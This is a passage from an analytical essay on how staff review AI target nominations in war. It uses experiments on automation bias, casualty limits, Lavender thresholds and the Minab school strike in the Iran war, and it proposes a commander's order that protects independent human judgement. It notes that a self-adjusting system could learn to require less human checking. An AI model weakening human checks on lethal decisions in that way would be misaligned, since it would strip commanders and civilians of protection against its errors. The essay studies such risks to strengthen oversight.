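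A simple warning may help people keep their own judgement. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested people who classified tissue samples with an AI that gave wrong recommendations for one type of sample. Warnings reduced their tendency to repeat the AI's mistake when they later worked without it. A technical adviser could give staff a much more specific warning, for example that the model confuses grain stores with ammunition depots in snow.

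Training probably helps, but the evidence is indirect. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public, and experienced radiologists did better than beginners. However, the cadets had chosen a military academy and the radiologists had spent years in their profession, so neither comparison isolates the effect of a training course. To measure that effect, an armed force could train a randomly chosen half of a group of officers, then give the whole group the same mixture of good and bad nominations.

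### What is independent review worth?

Suppose a system makes ten wrong nominations, and a reviewer who looks at the evidence independently would catch 80 per cent of them. Two would remain. If the same reviewer simply defers to the machine in half the cases, they would catch only four, and six would remain. In general:

errors remaining = wrong nominations × (1 − catch rate × share of cases judged independently)

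| Share of cases in which the reviewer defers | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
| 25% | 6 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 |
| 75% | 2 | 8 |
| All | 0 | 10 |

A reviewer's independence can therefore matter more than skill. Out of ten errors, a reviewer who would catch 90 per cent when using their own judgement, but defers to the machine half the time, misses 5.5 on average. One who would catch only 60 per cent but never defers misses four.

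The formula assumes that reviewers are as likely to defer on errors they would have caught as on those they would have missed. In practice, people defer more when they are unsure, so they sometimes defer on errors they would have missed anyway. Suppose a reviewer would miss two of ten errors when working alone, and defers on five of the ten. The formula gives six remaining errors, but the actual number is five if the reviewer defers on both of the errors they would have missed, and seven if they defer only on errors they would have caught.

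The same arithmetic applies to a second reviewer. If two people each catch 80 per cent of errors independently, an average of 0.4 of the ten errors will remain. If the second always accepts what the first has approved, an average of two will remain, the same as with one reviewer.

### When does overriding the machine do harm?

People can also make results worse by overriding a machine's good recommendations. Pearson and colleagues cite a face-matching study in which people using a simulated recognition system did worse than the system alone, because they overturned its correct answers and accepted its mistakes. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research finding that teams of people and AI frequently did worse than the AI alone, partly because people followed the AI when their own judgement was better.

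Based on the X-ray results, seeing the AI's opinion would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was right in more than about 26 per cent of cases, assuming the gains from good advice and losses from bad advice stayed the same. For students, who gained 13.0 points from good advice and lost 9.6 from bad advice, the threshold would be about 42 per cent. Ignoring a machine that is usually right would therefore reduce average accuracy.

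If 90 of 100 nominations are right, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones but also rejects 20 per cent of the right ones would stop eight wrongful attacks and reject 18 valid targets. Mistakes would rise from ten to 20. If only 60 were right, the same reviewer would cut mistakes from 40 to 20. The case against human override is therefore strongest when tests in similar conditions show that the machine is more accurate than the reviewer, and the reviewer has no evidence that the machine lacks. The warehouse model falls far short of that standard, because about three in four of its flags in this district are wrong.

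Review can still be worthwhile with the more accurate system, because a count of mistakes gives rejecting a valid target the same weight as a wrongful attack. In the example with 90 correct nominations, review is worthwhile if a wrongful attack is more than 2.25 times as bad as rejecting a valid target. It surely is when the valid target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, but wrongly rejecting a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town could lead to as many deaths as a wrongful attack.

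It also matters whether a person overrides the machine to hold fire or to attack. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An officer who doubts a target the machine has nominated can usually ask for another look, but one who attacks something the machine has identified as civilian needs strong evidence that the machine is wrong.

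## How can a commander's guidance protect subordinates' judgement?

Staff who are meant to judge a target before they see the machine's answer will do so only if someone organises their work that way. The commander should do this through guidance, the instructions that set the purpose, limits and priorities of an operation.

Many armed forces already teach commanders to leave room for subordinates to think. Under mission command, a superior sets the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates choose the means. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) quotes US Army doctrine, which describes an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". For example, a commander might order a captain's company to keep the enemy's guns from firing on a bridge until noon. If the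 guns move at ten, the captain can change the plan without asking, because the captain knows its purpose.

*The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) traces the American version of mission command to reformers who borrowed from the Prussian army and later studied how outnumbered German forces fought on the Eastern Front. The idea regained favour after 2012 because centralised control had failed to keep up with events in Iraq and Afghanistan. It depends on competence, trust and a shared understanding of the aim, and on superiors who accept some risk.

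Mission command lets an analyst choose how to carry out a task, but it doesn't settle whether the analyst may reject a target that the commander's own AI system has nominated. Suppose an analyst thinks the yellow box on the warehouse is wrong. The commander has told the staff to use the platform and has perhaps praised it in front of visitors, so the analyst's doubt can look like defiance or a failure to understand the new equipment. Matei and Reed pass on a warning that people who trust AI too much could put it in the "de facto role of commanding human teams".

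The paper's own proposal could make this worse, because subordinates can disagree with an alert only if they can open the evidence behind it. The proposal would send detailed data up from the field and only short, selected guidance back down. In the paper's opening scene, a Ukrainian captain sees a single alert about a suspected armoured column and requests a strike without looking at the full feeds. This would spare a busy captain from sorting through a lot of data, but if the column were a line of lorries carrying civilians, the captain would have no way of noticing.

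### How a casualty limit can become a standard

A commander who wants to delegate decisions but keep some control over them may set a numerical limit. US forces did this for years with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the highest number of expected civilian casualties at which a particular commander could approve a strike without asking a superior. According to Adams (2017), the value could be zero in the war against the Islamic State, in which case the decision on a strike with even one expected civilian casualty went to the defence secretary or the president.

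The number limited the commander's authority and did not determine whether a strike was lawful. But the American procedure made it easy to confuse authority with lawfulness. According to Adams, the staff asked in the same final step whether the harm would be excessive and whether the decision had to go to a higher level.

A cut-off of five would let a commander approve the warehouse strike alone even if the enemy's guns had left the district, which would make the three expected deaths excessive. The commander would have to ask for permission under a cut-off of zero, even if the guns were about to open fire and the strike was lawful.

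The purpose of the numbers was disputed from the start. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily that they grew out of a missed chance on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A drone had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, in Kandahar. A military lawyer in Tampa objected to a strike because nobody could prove who the four people around him were. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards, but Omar drove away. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten says the numbers were mainly for use against "the lawyers and other second guessers". If the limit was six and there were four people near the target, a general could strike without an argument.

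On this account, the limit was partly a way to end a discussion, but its later defenders valued it for prompting discussion. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called it a "forcing mechanism" for talking about which civilian casualties were acceptable.

Higher approval did not always add much scrutiny. Gersten later helped to run the campaign against the Islamic State, and sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for authority to risk 15 civilians. He says Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. Having to ask may still have prevented some weak requests, because an officer might wake a general only when the case is strong.

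The limit also failed if the estimate was wrong, because staff would not refer a decision upwards if they did not know about the people at risk. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had blocked video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there. The investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved it if he had known.

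The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018 because it did not find them "effective or useful". Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, thought they should stay, and told Defense Daily that civilians fared better when the number was low. That is plausible, but a low number may also reflect care that senior commanders were already taking, in which case the number was only part of the reason civilians fared better.

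A high limit on civilian deaths can weaken subordinates' judgement. The Israeli military had four levels of permitted risk, which allowed for no civilian deaths in a strike or for up to five, ten or 20. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached ten. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, an order gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike, even when targeting the lowest-ranking fighters. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation (Kingsley, 2024), reports that this level became the standard. From November, the military halved the limit for some low-ranking militants. It acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had consistently obeyed the law.

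The order delegated a great deal of authority to lower-level officers. A senior officer quoted by Ynetnews said that carrying out thousands of strikes in a short time required them to give approvals that senior commanders usually reserved for themselves. Mission command also delegates decisions, but this order gave officers a number without the reasoning they needed. A second order limited the number of civilians that all strikes combined could endanger to 500 a day. Military officials described this limit as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota. The military removed the limit two days later.

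Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that such numbers act as anchors, with commanders adjusting their judgement around the permitted figure. Her own wording shows how easily this happens, because she calls the cut-off a threshold for "acceptable" civilian casualties, whereas Adams defined it only as the limit of a commander's authority. The Israeli case does not prove that the number caused the change, because the military also widened its list of targets and many officers were shocked and angry. But an officer with permission to risk 20 civilian lives did not have to justify to a superior risking 12 to kill a low-ranking fighter.

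### Confidence thresholds as policy

A score can become a standard in the same way. A commander might tell the staff to act on every detection that scores above 0.85, although that score does not necessarily mean an 85 per cent chance that the target is real. A commander who gives this order is deciding how many mistakes the headquarters will accept.

The reported history of Israel's Lavender system shows how pressure can affect a threshold. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) reports that the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked and found an error rate of about 10 per cent. The army then reportedly approved the system for general use. The military denies that it uses AI to incriminate people and says that an analyst must independently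 examine every target.

A random sample of several hundred is enough to estimate accuracy to within a few percentage points. But even at 90 per cent accuracy, a list of 37,000 people, its reported peak, would include about 3,700 mistakes. The sample also measured accuracy only at the threshold in use at the time. One officer told the magazine that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The people this added had lower ratings, so a larger share of them were probably innocent, and the 90 per cent figure no longer described the list. Another officer, quoted in Truthout's *Report Israeli Army Uses AI to Produce Palestinian Targets for Assassination*, said he had added about 1,200 targets to a tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen.

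A commander can prevent this by keeping the authority to change the threshold and requiring a new sample after each change. It is also safer to use the threshold only to decide what people examine first, and to require them to reach their own conclusion about whatever they examine.

A more elaborate proposal would adjust the checks automatically. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff note in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* that satellites and AI could produce thousands of detections within seconds, each of which would have to wait for an analyst. They suggest giving the commander a dial, perhaps from 0 to 100, to set how much risk is acceptable. For every detection, software would combine this setting with the AI's confidence to work out which steps a person must check.

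The calculation uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. In their example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, while a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. This makes four combinations, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For each combination, the designers have written a rule that calls for minimum human involvement (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1). Suppose the four rules give 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5:

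human involvement = 0.25 × (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5

The result is moderate involvement, in which a person checks the AI's work only if its confidence or its assessment of collateral risk does not meet a strict threshold. Above 0.75, a person would verify every step. Below 0.25, nobody would have to check the AI's work before an officer gave the final authorisation, which the proposal always reserves for a human.

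The dial would at least make explicit how much risk the commander chooses to accept. Lowrance and colleagues expect commanders to accept little risk in a crowded city and more when the enemy is about to overrun their troops. They also want analysts to search some images without cues from the AI, which is a good way to find targets it has missed. They had not yet tested the design.

But the dial depends on a confidence score. In the snow-covered district, where a score of 0.91 could mean a 17 per cent chance, the software might remove checks where people need them. A single dial also combines danger to a commander's own troops with danger to civilians, although a commander could reasonably accept more danger to troops without accepting more danger to civilians. At the lowest level of involvement, the officer who authorises the strike would receive a file that no other person had checked.

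Lowrance and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn how much human involvement to require from whether people had to correct its past decisions. This could go badly wrong, because staff who defer to the machine make few corrections, and the system would learn to require less checking. In a safer version, the setting for human involvement could add checks but never remove the verification of the target or the search for civilians.

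### Rewriting an order

Consider an invented order for the headquarters that is studying the warehouse:

> The platform is our main source of targets. Analysts will forward every nomination that scores 0.85 or more unless they can show that it is wrong. The duty officer may approve any strike likely to kill five civilians or fewer. Each shift will forward at least 40 nominations. Analysts will explain any delay to the chief of staff.

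Under this order a person still approves every strike, but approval is the default. An analyst who does nothing lets the nomination through, while an analyst with a doubt needs proof and must face the chief of staff. The commander could replace the order with this one:

To protect subordinates' judgement, a commander's guidance for a platform that finds buildings that may hold ammunition could set these rules. The platform's score decides what staff examine first and is not evidence that a building is a lawful target. A reviewer who has not seen the platform's label, score or summary examines the original images and reports, then records what the building appears to be, the evidence and its date, and the main doubt. A nomination needs support from a source the platform did not use, and a search for civilians made within the past two hours. If the reviewer disagrees with the platform, or sources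 conflict, the nomination stops, and the deputy commander hears both views and records a decision with reasons. If the target is about to fire, the reviewer tells the commander of the doubt at once, and the commander decides. Whoever approves a strike records why the expected civilian harm is not excessive, and only the commander may approve a strike if the staff expect any civilian deaths. There is no quota for nominations, and nobody is penalised for a delay caused by a stated doubt. Only the commander may change the threshold or the use of the platform, in writing and after a new test.

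Clause 1 gives the system a purpose and a limit. It also shifts the burden of proof. The first order required analysts to presume that anything that scored 0.85 was a military objective. But the Pentagon's law of war manual, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

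Clause 2 sets a standing requirement to decide before seeing the machine's answer, which is the remedy the experiments best support. A written doubt is also more useful to the commander than a signature.

Clause 3 defines what counts as checking. The Israeli military says it required an independent examination of each target, but at least eight officers told the Times that the amount of verification varied by unit. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas. Three officers said that in other units a listing by Lavender was enough, although the military says superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on that alone. An order that requires only "verification" allows both practices.

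The time limit in the same clause responds to another reported failure. In November 2023 the Israeli air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He was no longer there, and the strike killed two women. Two hours is arbitrary, however, and people could come to treat any search within that limit as recent enough, when even an hour-old search is too old if a bus has just stopped outside the warehouse.

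Clause 4 names someone who must respond when a doubt is raised. In November and December 2023, Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians, but little or nothing happened for at least several weeks, according to internal assessments that the Times reviewed. The deputy commander is better placed to hear dissent than the officer who runs the platform, who would be judging their own project. The exception for a target about to fire is necessary because waiting could also lead to deaths.

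Under Clause 5, the casualty number again serves as a trigger for higher approval. The clause requires a sentence about harm to civilians even when the estimate is zero, which gives the officer a reason to ask how anyone knows that the building is empty.

Clause 6 removes the quota. Five Israeli officers told the Times that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. The military's public statements also presented volume as an achievement. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) quotes a statement about producing targets on a large scale. The protection for delay covers only a stated doubt, so that nobody can use it to avoid a decision indefinitely. Clause 7 stops a shift that is short of targets from lowering the threshold.

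The new order leaves the reviewer free to reach their own finding. A commander can still influence that finding by remarking that the warehouse is obviously a depot, so the commander should speak last. A target for the number of rejections would be no better than one for approvals, because either would push the reviewer towards a particular answer.

Only part of the order comes from existing doctrine and law. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose mandatory human checkpoints at defined thresholds and decision logs that others can audit, which are similar to the order's stopping points and written records. They also argue that the people involved must be able to challenge and override the system.

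| Part of the order | Basis |
|---|---|
| The commander sets purpose and limits, subordinates use their judgement | Existing US Army doctrine |
| Presumption that a building is protected | Existing US law of war manual |
| Verifying the target and looking for civilians | Existing law of armed conflict |
| Mandatory checkpoints and decision logs | Proposal by Annett and Giordano |
| Review before seeing the machine's answer | Inference from experiments |
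| A named person to hear dissent, no quota, no penalty for delay | Inference from reported failures |

### Would the new order work in practice?

The new order fixes the worst inconsistency in the Israeli accounts, which was in how much evidence each unit required. Because the order leaves the answer open, two reviewers might still disagree about similar warehouses, and one objection is that a family's safety should not depend on who is on shift. But if they disagree while applying the same standard, the commander has learned that the evidence is ambiguous. The order lets people judge a target for themselves, but it does not let them change what the system does, as the officer who added 1,200 targets did on his own initiative.

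Superiors may also interfere. Matei and Reed warn that senior commanders who can see everything on a screen will be tempted to supervise every tactical decision. Gersten makes the same complaint about drone video, which drew distant superiors and lawyers into decisions that commanders used to make alone. Jensen and Kwon favour educating leaders about how the systems combine data into recommendations. This would help, but an educated general can still influence a reviewer by giving an opinion on a target before the review is finished.

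A simple rule would let superiors stop a strike at any time but bar them from commenting on whether a target is valid until the reviewer has recorded an assessment. This keeps the benefit of having a second person check the strike. The lawyer in Tampa, though far from Kandahar, raised a fair question about the four unidentified people.

A harder problem is that people might never use the dissent procedure. A junior analyst who has read clause 6 may still suspect that objecting will hurt their chances of promotion. The commander can look for signs of this fear in the log. If 90 of 100 nominations are right, the reviewer in the previous section's example should object to about 26 of the 100, counting both the wrong ones caught and the right ones mistakenly rejected. A log with no objections after 100 nominations would be strong evidence that reviewers were copying the machine or keeping quiet.

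The warehouse model would cause the opposite problem. Of the 67 buildings it flags, 49 are not depots, and the same reviewer would object to about 43 of the 67. The deputy commander could not hear that many disputes in a night. It would be wiser to stop using the model for nominations until someone has retrained it on images of snow than to relax the rule.

The expected number of objections is only a rough guide, since a better reviewer would mistakenly reject fewer valid targets. A headquarters could test its reviewers more directly in an exercise, by adding nominations it knows to be false and counting how many they reject.

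### When must a subordinate refuse?

Subordinates have a last resort in customary law, which requires soldiers to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. The Israeli military court that tried border policemen for killing villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956 wrote that the unlawfulness of such an order should fly above it like a black flag.

The duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders covers few of the doubts that people have about targets. An analyst who thinks there is a fair chance that a targeted warehouse holds grain has good reason to object, but an order to strike it would probably not be manifestly unlawful. Refusal is also risky, because American military law generally lets troops infer that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, and a soldier who refuses may have to defend that decision in court. The duty to refuse therefore cannot replace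 a procedure for handling ordinary doubts.

Only a person with authority over the recipient can give an order, so a machine's recommendation is not one. An analyst who rejects a machine's nomination has not disobeyed anyone, however much the commander trusts the system.

This changes if a commander orders the staff to act on the output. According to +972 Magazine's sources, when Lavender classified someone as a militant, officers had to treat that essentially as an order and were not required to look at the underlying intelligence. If that is true, the order came from the commanders who imposed the rule. An order that forbids feasible checks conflicts with the duty to verify targets, and the case for refusing it is stronger when it covers thousands of people than when it concerns one doubtful warehouse. A subordinate who is unsure whether they have been given an order can ask the commander,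 "Are you ordering me to attack this building, or telling me what the system recommends?"

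## Can advisers keep up with the pace of AI-assisted targeting?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of their war against Iran, the US and Israel reportedly struck a target about every 86 seconds. No adviser can properly review each target at that rate. But advisers can do much of their work before a campaign, and a technical adviser's warning about a system applies to every target that passes through it. The campaign's most notorious mistake, a strike on a school, reportedly came from a record that had been wrong for about ten years, so a check before the war might have caught it.

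### What do the Iran figures count?

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Just Security gives a similar number for targets the United States selected, and calls it ten times what staffs could process before Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives a similar number for targets suggested by Claude, an Anthropic language model that ran inside Maven. These are three different claims. Finding 1,000 new targets overnight would have been far more than sorting a list analysts had kept for years, and we can't tell from the number alone which the software did.

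A second figure comes from a sworn court filing in June 2026, in which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows. Those workflows had helped to deliver "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", according to Just Security. The oath makes the count more credible, but contributing to a workflow could mean nominating a target or only editing a summary.

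The first day seems to have been exceptional. If the 96 hours were the first four days of the war, and both figures cover the same strikes, the forces struck about 333 targets on each of the next three days. The 13,000 targets struck in 38 days average 342 a day, or about 430 if the forces reached that total within a month, as O'Connor says. A long target list prepared before the war would explain the high first-day figure, but so would the number of aircraft and missiles commanders had ready.

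AI probably played some part in many of these strikes. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said US forces used Maven in Iran to combine intelligence and plan strikes. None of the totals shows how many targets the staff would have missed without the software, or how many of the chosen targets were wrong.

### How many lawyers would it take?

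The number of lawyers who must be on duty at any moment is:

lawyers on duty = targets per day × minutes per target ÷ 1,440

Ten lawyers on duty at all times could review 1,000 targets a day for about 14 minutes each. To review each target for 30 minutes, the headquarters would need 21 lawyers on duty at all times, which means 42 working 12-hour shifts.

| Targets per day | Lawyers on duty at 5 minutes each | At 30 minutes each | At 60 minutes each |
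|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (average over 38 days) | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| 500 (2,000 in 96 hours) | 2 | 11 | 21 |
| 1,000 (first day) | 4 | 21 | 42 |

The calculation assumes that targets arrive evenly, that one lawyer reviews each, that lawyers take no breaks and consult no colleagues, and that all the work happens on the day of the strike. Assuming an even flow makes the numbers too low. If half of the 1,000 targets arrived within six hours, 42 lawyers would have to be on duty during those hours to give each target 30 minutes.

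The last assumption makes the numbers too high, because lawyers can review fixed targets in advance. Half an hour on each of 1,000 targets is 500 hours, which ten lawyers could finish in five ten-hour days. Montgomery's planning group began work more than eight months before the Kosovo campaign. A shortage of lawyers is therefore a poor excuse for leaving a fixed target unreviewed. Rechecking the evidence could take longer. If an analyst needed two hours to compare old and new satellite images of each site, 1,000 sites would take 2,000 hours, and the checks would be of little use unless staff did them shortly before the attack.

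Dynamic targets do not allow that much time for legal review. Army leaders hope for 1,000 decisions an hour. At that rate, a half-hour legal review of each decision would occupy 500 lawyers at once, more than any armed force will provide.

The number of targets has less effect on a technical adviser's workload. Someone has to test each new version of the software and find out how it performs in local conditions, whether the headquarters uses it for ten targets or 1,000. A technical adviser would still have to look at unusual cases, but most of the work depends on how often the system and the conditions change.

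Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Several Senate bills would require some form of human control, but Just Security points out that they do not settle how much time a person needs to exercise it effectively. Without a minimum review time, a headquarters could meet the requirement with a reviewer who has only 14 seconds per target.

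### The school in Minab

On the war's first day, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The school once shared a compound with a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but satellite images show that by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026).

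The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that within two weeks of the strike, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault and suggested outdated targeting data as a possible cause. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency had classified the building as a military target when it was still part of the base.

Anonymous sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform alerted staff to verify old intelligence again, but that senior officials ignored the alerts for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). In a Chinese-language report for the Xinhua news agency, Yuan (2026) writes that Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts short of time first updated the files on "high-level" ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft, that most directly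 threatened US forces. Many "low-level" files, including Minab's, were still out of date when the war began.

If this is right, senior officers disregarded a warning, but Minab is an imperfect test of whether they would listen to an adviser. The reported warnings were database alerts, and these accounts do not describe a lawyer or an engineer objecting to this target. An alert that appears on many files is easy to override, because it is the same whether a base has a new gate or is now partly a school. Someone who had looked at a recent image could have told the commander that it showed a playground.

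One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. According to Torpey, who summarises a Bloomberg investigation, the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the notes never reached the people who planned the strike. An adviser who reviewed only the target file would not have seen the notes either.

Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven. Some had expected it to flag stale records or contradictory intelligence, though it is unclear why they did. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*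 cites sources who blamed people. It notes that human reviewers with the same old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared satellite images.

Both explanations can be true. The record was wrong before Maven processed it, and some users apparently believed that Maven would have detected the error. A technical adviser could have corrected that belief with one sentence at the start of the campaign, without taking time from any individual target. This is the best argument from Minab for having such an adviser, although it depends on officials' descriptions of a report that the public cannot read.

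According to Torpey, the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk by roughly 90 per cent over recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody on those teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Nine more people working 12-hour days would have had 1,080 hours in the ten days before the war, or about an hour for each of 1,000 targets. They would have had other duties, but their salaries would have been very small compared with the cost of the campaign.

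The investigation has not publicly settled these questions. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July report for CNN. As of early July, nobody had ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual full review of the imagery and other intelligence. An American official said the investigation was meant to replace that review, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years. Cohen's sources also said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the interviews while strikes continued. If so, commanders still choosing targets could not use the interviews to avoid a similar mistake. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

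In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The finding about the point of impact is consistent with the outdated-data explanation, since a missile can hit the building it was aimed at even if that building was the wrong target.

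### The 20-second approvals in Gaza

The reports about Israel's Lavender system describe a much shorter check. One intelligence officer told +972 Magazine in 2024 that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The Israeli military says an analyst must examine every target independently. If Mimran is right about the target room, the 20-second check was only one of several steps.

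Both accounts may be partly right, since verification reportedly varied between units. Records of how long reviewers kept each file open, and what they opened, would do much to settle the dispute, but neither side has published any.

The officer's numbers suggest that workload was not the only problem. Fifty targets at 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes. Five minutes each would have taken a little over four hours, which is demanding but possible within a shift, unless he had a lot of other work. If his account is accurate, the headquarters could have required longer checks but did not. More advisers would not have changed that without an order requiring staff to consult them.

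### When does speed save lives?

Commanders have good reasons to want speed. Admiral Cooper said in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". When a launcher is about to fire at a town or a barracks, ten minutes of legal discussion may lead to more deaths than it prevents. There is also a case for striking fixed sites quickly on the first day of a war, since the enemy will start moving people and equipment out as soon as the bombing begins. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth went further and complained of "stupid rules of engagement" that interfere with winning.

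Minab does not fit this argument well. According to Yuan, the staff did update the files on the launchers and aircraft that made speed urgent. The neglected files were for less important targets, where a delay would usually have done less harm. The planners apparently prioritized targets sensibly for protecting their own troops, but they then attacked the lowest-priority ones without finishing the updates.

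The pace also probably did not bring the war closer to an end. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Fast strikes may still have saved many American and Israeli lives by destroying launchers early.

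### What could save the advisers' time?

Before a war, lawyers can review whole classes of target, such as radar stations or naval bases, and set the conditions for attacking them. This saves them from repeating the same legal reasoning 200 times. But advance review would not have protected the school, because a Revolutionary Guard naval base is an obvious military objective and the file identified the site as part of one. Approval of a class has to lapse for any site that nobody has looked at recently. A commander could, for example, require an image from the past month, though this would take more analysts and satellite time.

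Another option is to send advisers only the doubtful cases. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require extra human review of uncertain or anomalous AI outputs, according to Just Security. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and that the staff mark 200 as doubtful, including 40 of the wrong ones. At half an hour each, reviewing the 200 in a day would take five lawyers on duty around the clock, instead of the 21 needed for all 1,000. But the other ten wrong nominations would go through without any adviser seeing them.

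A random sample would help to catch this. Advisers could also review 80 of the 800 unmarked nominations, which would require only one more lawyer on duty. They would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the ten errors, assuming that they recognised it. If they found one, the commander would know that the sorting was missing errors. How the staff define doubt matters even more. A file that has listed the same naval base for ten years contains no contradictions and may look more certain than one that an analyst updated yesterday. The age of the evidence or the likely number of civilians should therefore be enough on its own to send a case to an adviser, whatever the system's confidence.

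Advisers can also review the system and its data instead of individual targets. A data scientist could search the entire list for sites with no recent image, then compare their coordinates with public maps of schools and hospitals. This search would have had a good chance of finding Minab, but it would also produce false matches, and someone would have to check each one. It is harder to learn about records outside the system, such as the analyst's notes from 2019.

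Palantir has since added features that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Torpey reports that a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg the features had already caught some anomalies. This is an improvement if they work, but users need to know how many errors the features miss. People who trusted Maven to check the records before it could will probably check even less themselves now that it can. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI features that prevent such harm, and so do not get them.

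AI could help the lawyers too. Federal News Network's *Military legal advisors are about to get a boost from artificial intelligence* describes an early project in which the Air Force paid a company, VISIMO, to work with West Point on a tool that reviews target packages, which are often long slide decks. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, hoped it would let lawyers concentrate on the most important information. Alex Heit of VISIMO cited an attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital, which he attributed to mistaken coordinates and thought another review might have prevented. A person would still decide whether to authorise a strike.

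Checking coordinates and dates is a good use for such a tool, because the work is tedious and people make mistakes when they hurry. But a tool that read only the target package would have found a consistent file on a naval base at Minab. It needs separate data, such as the no-strike list or a current map, to add anything to what the lawyer already has. The tool could also make the lawyer's review worse if its summary left out an awkward detail, and a lawyer with a few minutes per target would have little chance of noticing.

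The remaining option is to slow the process down. At half an hour per target, spreading 1,000 strikes over three days instead of one would reduce the number of lawyers needed on duty from 21 to seven, but it would give the enemy two more days to move or fire its weapons. Delaying only the less urgent strikes would reduce this disadvantage. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 targets are fixed sites with outdated files and no urgent military importance. The commander could strike the other 900 on the first day while ten analysts checked those sites. At two hours per site, the checks would take two ten-hour days.

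## Who is responsible, and what do the rules require?

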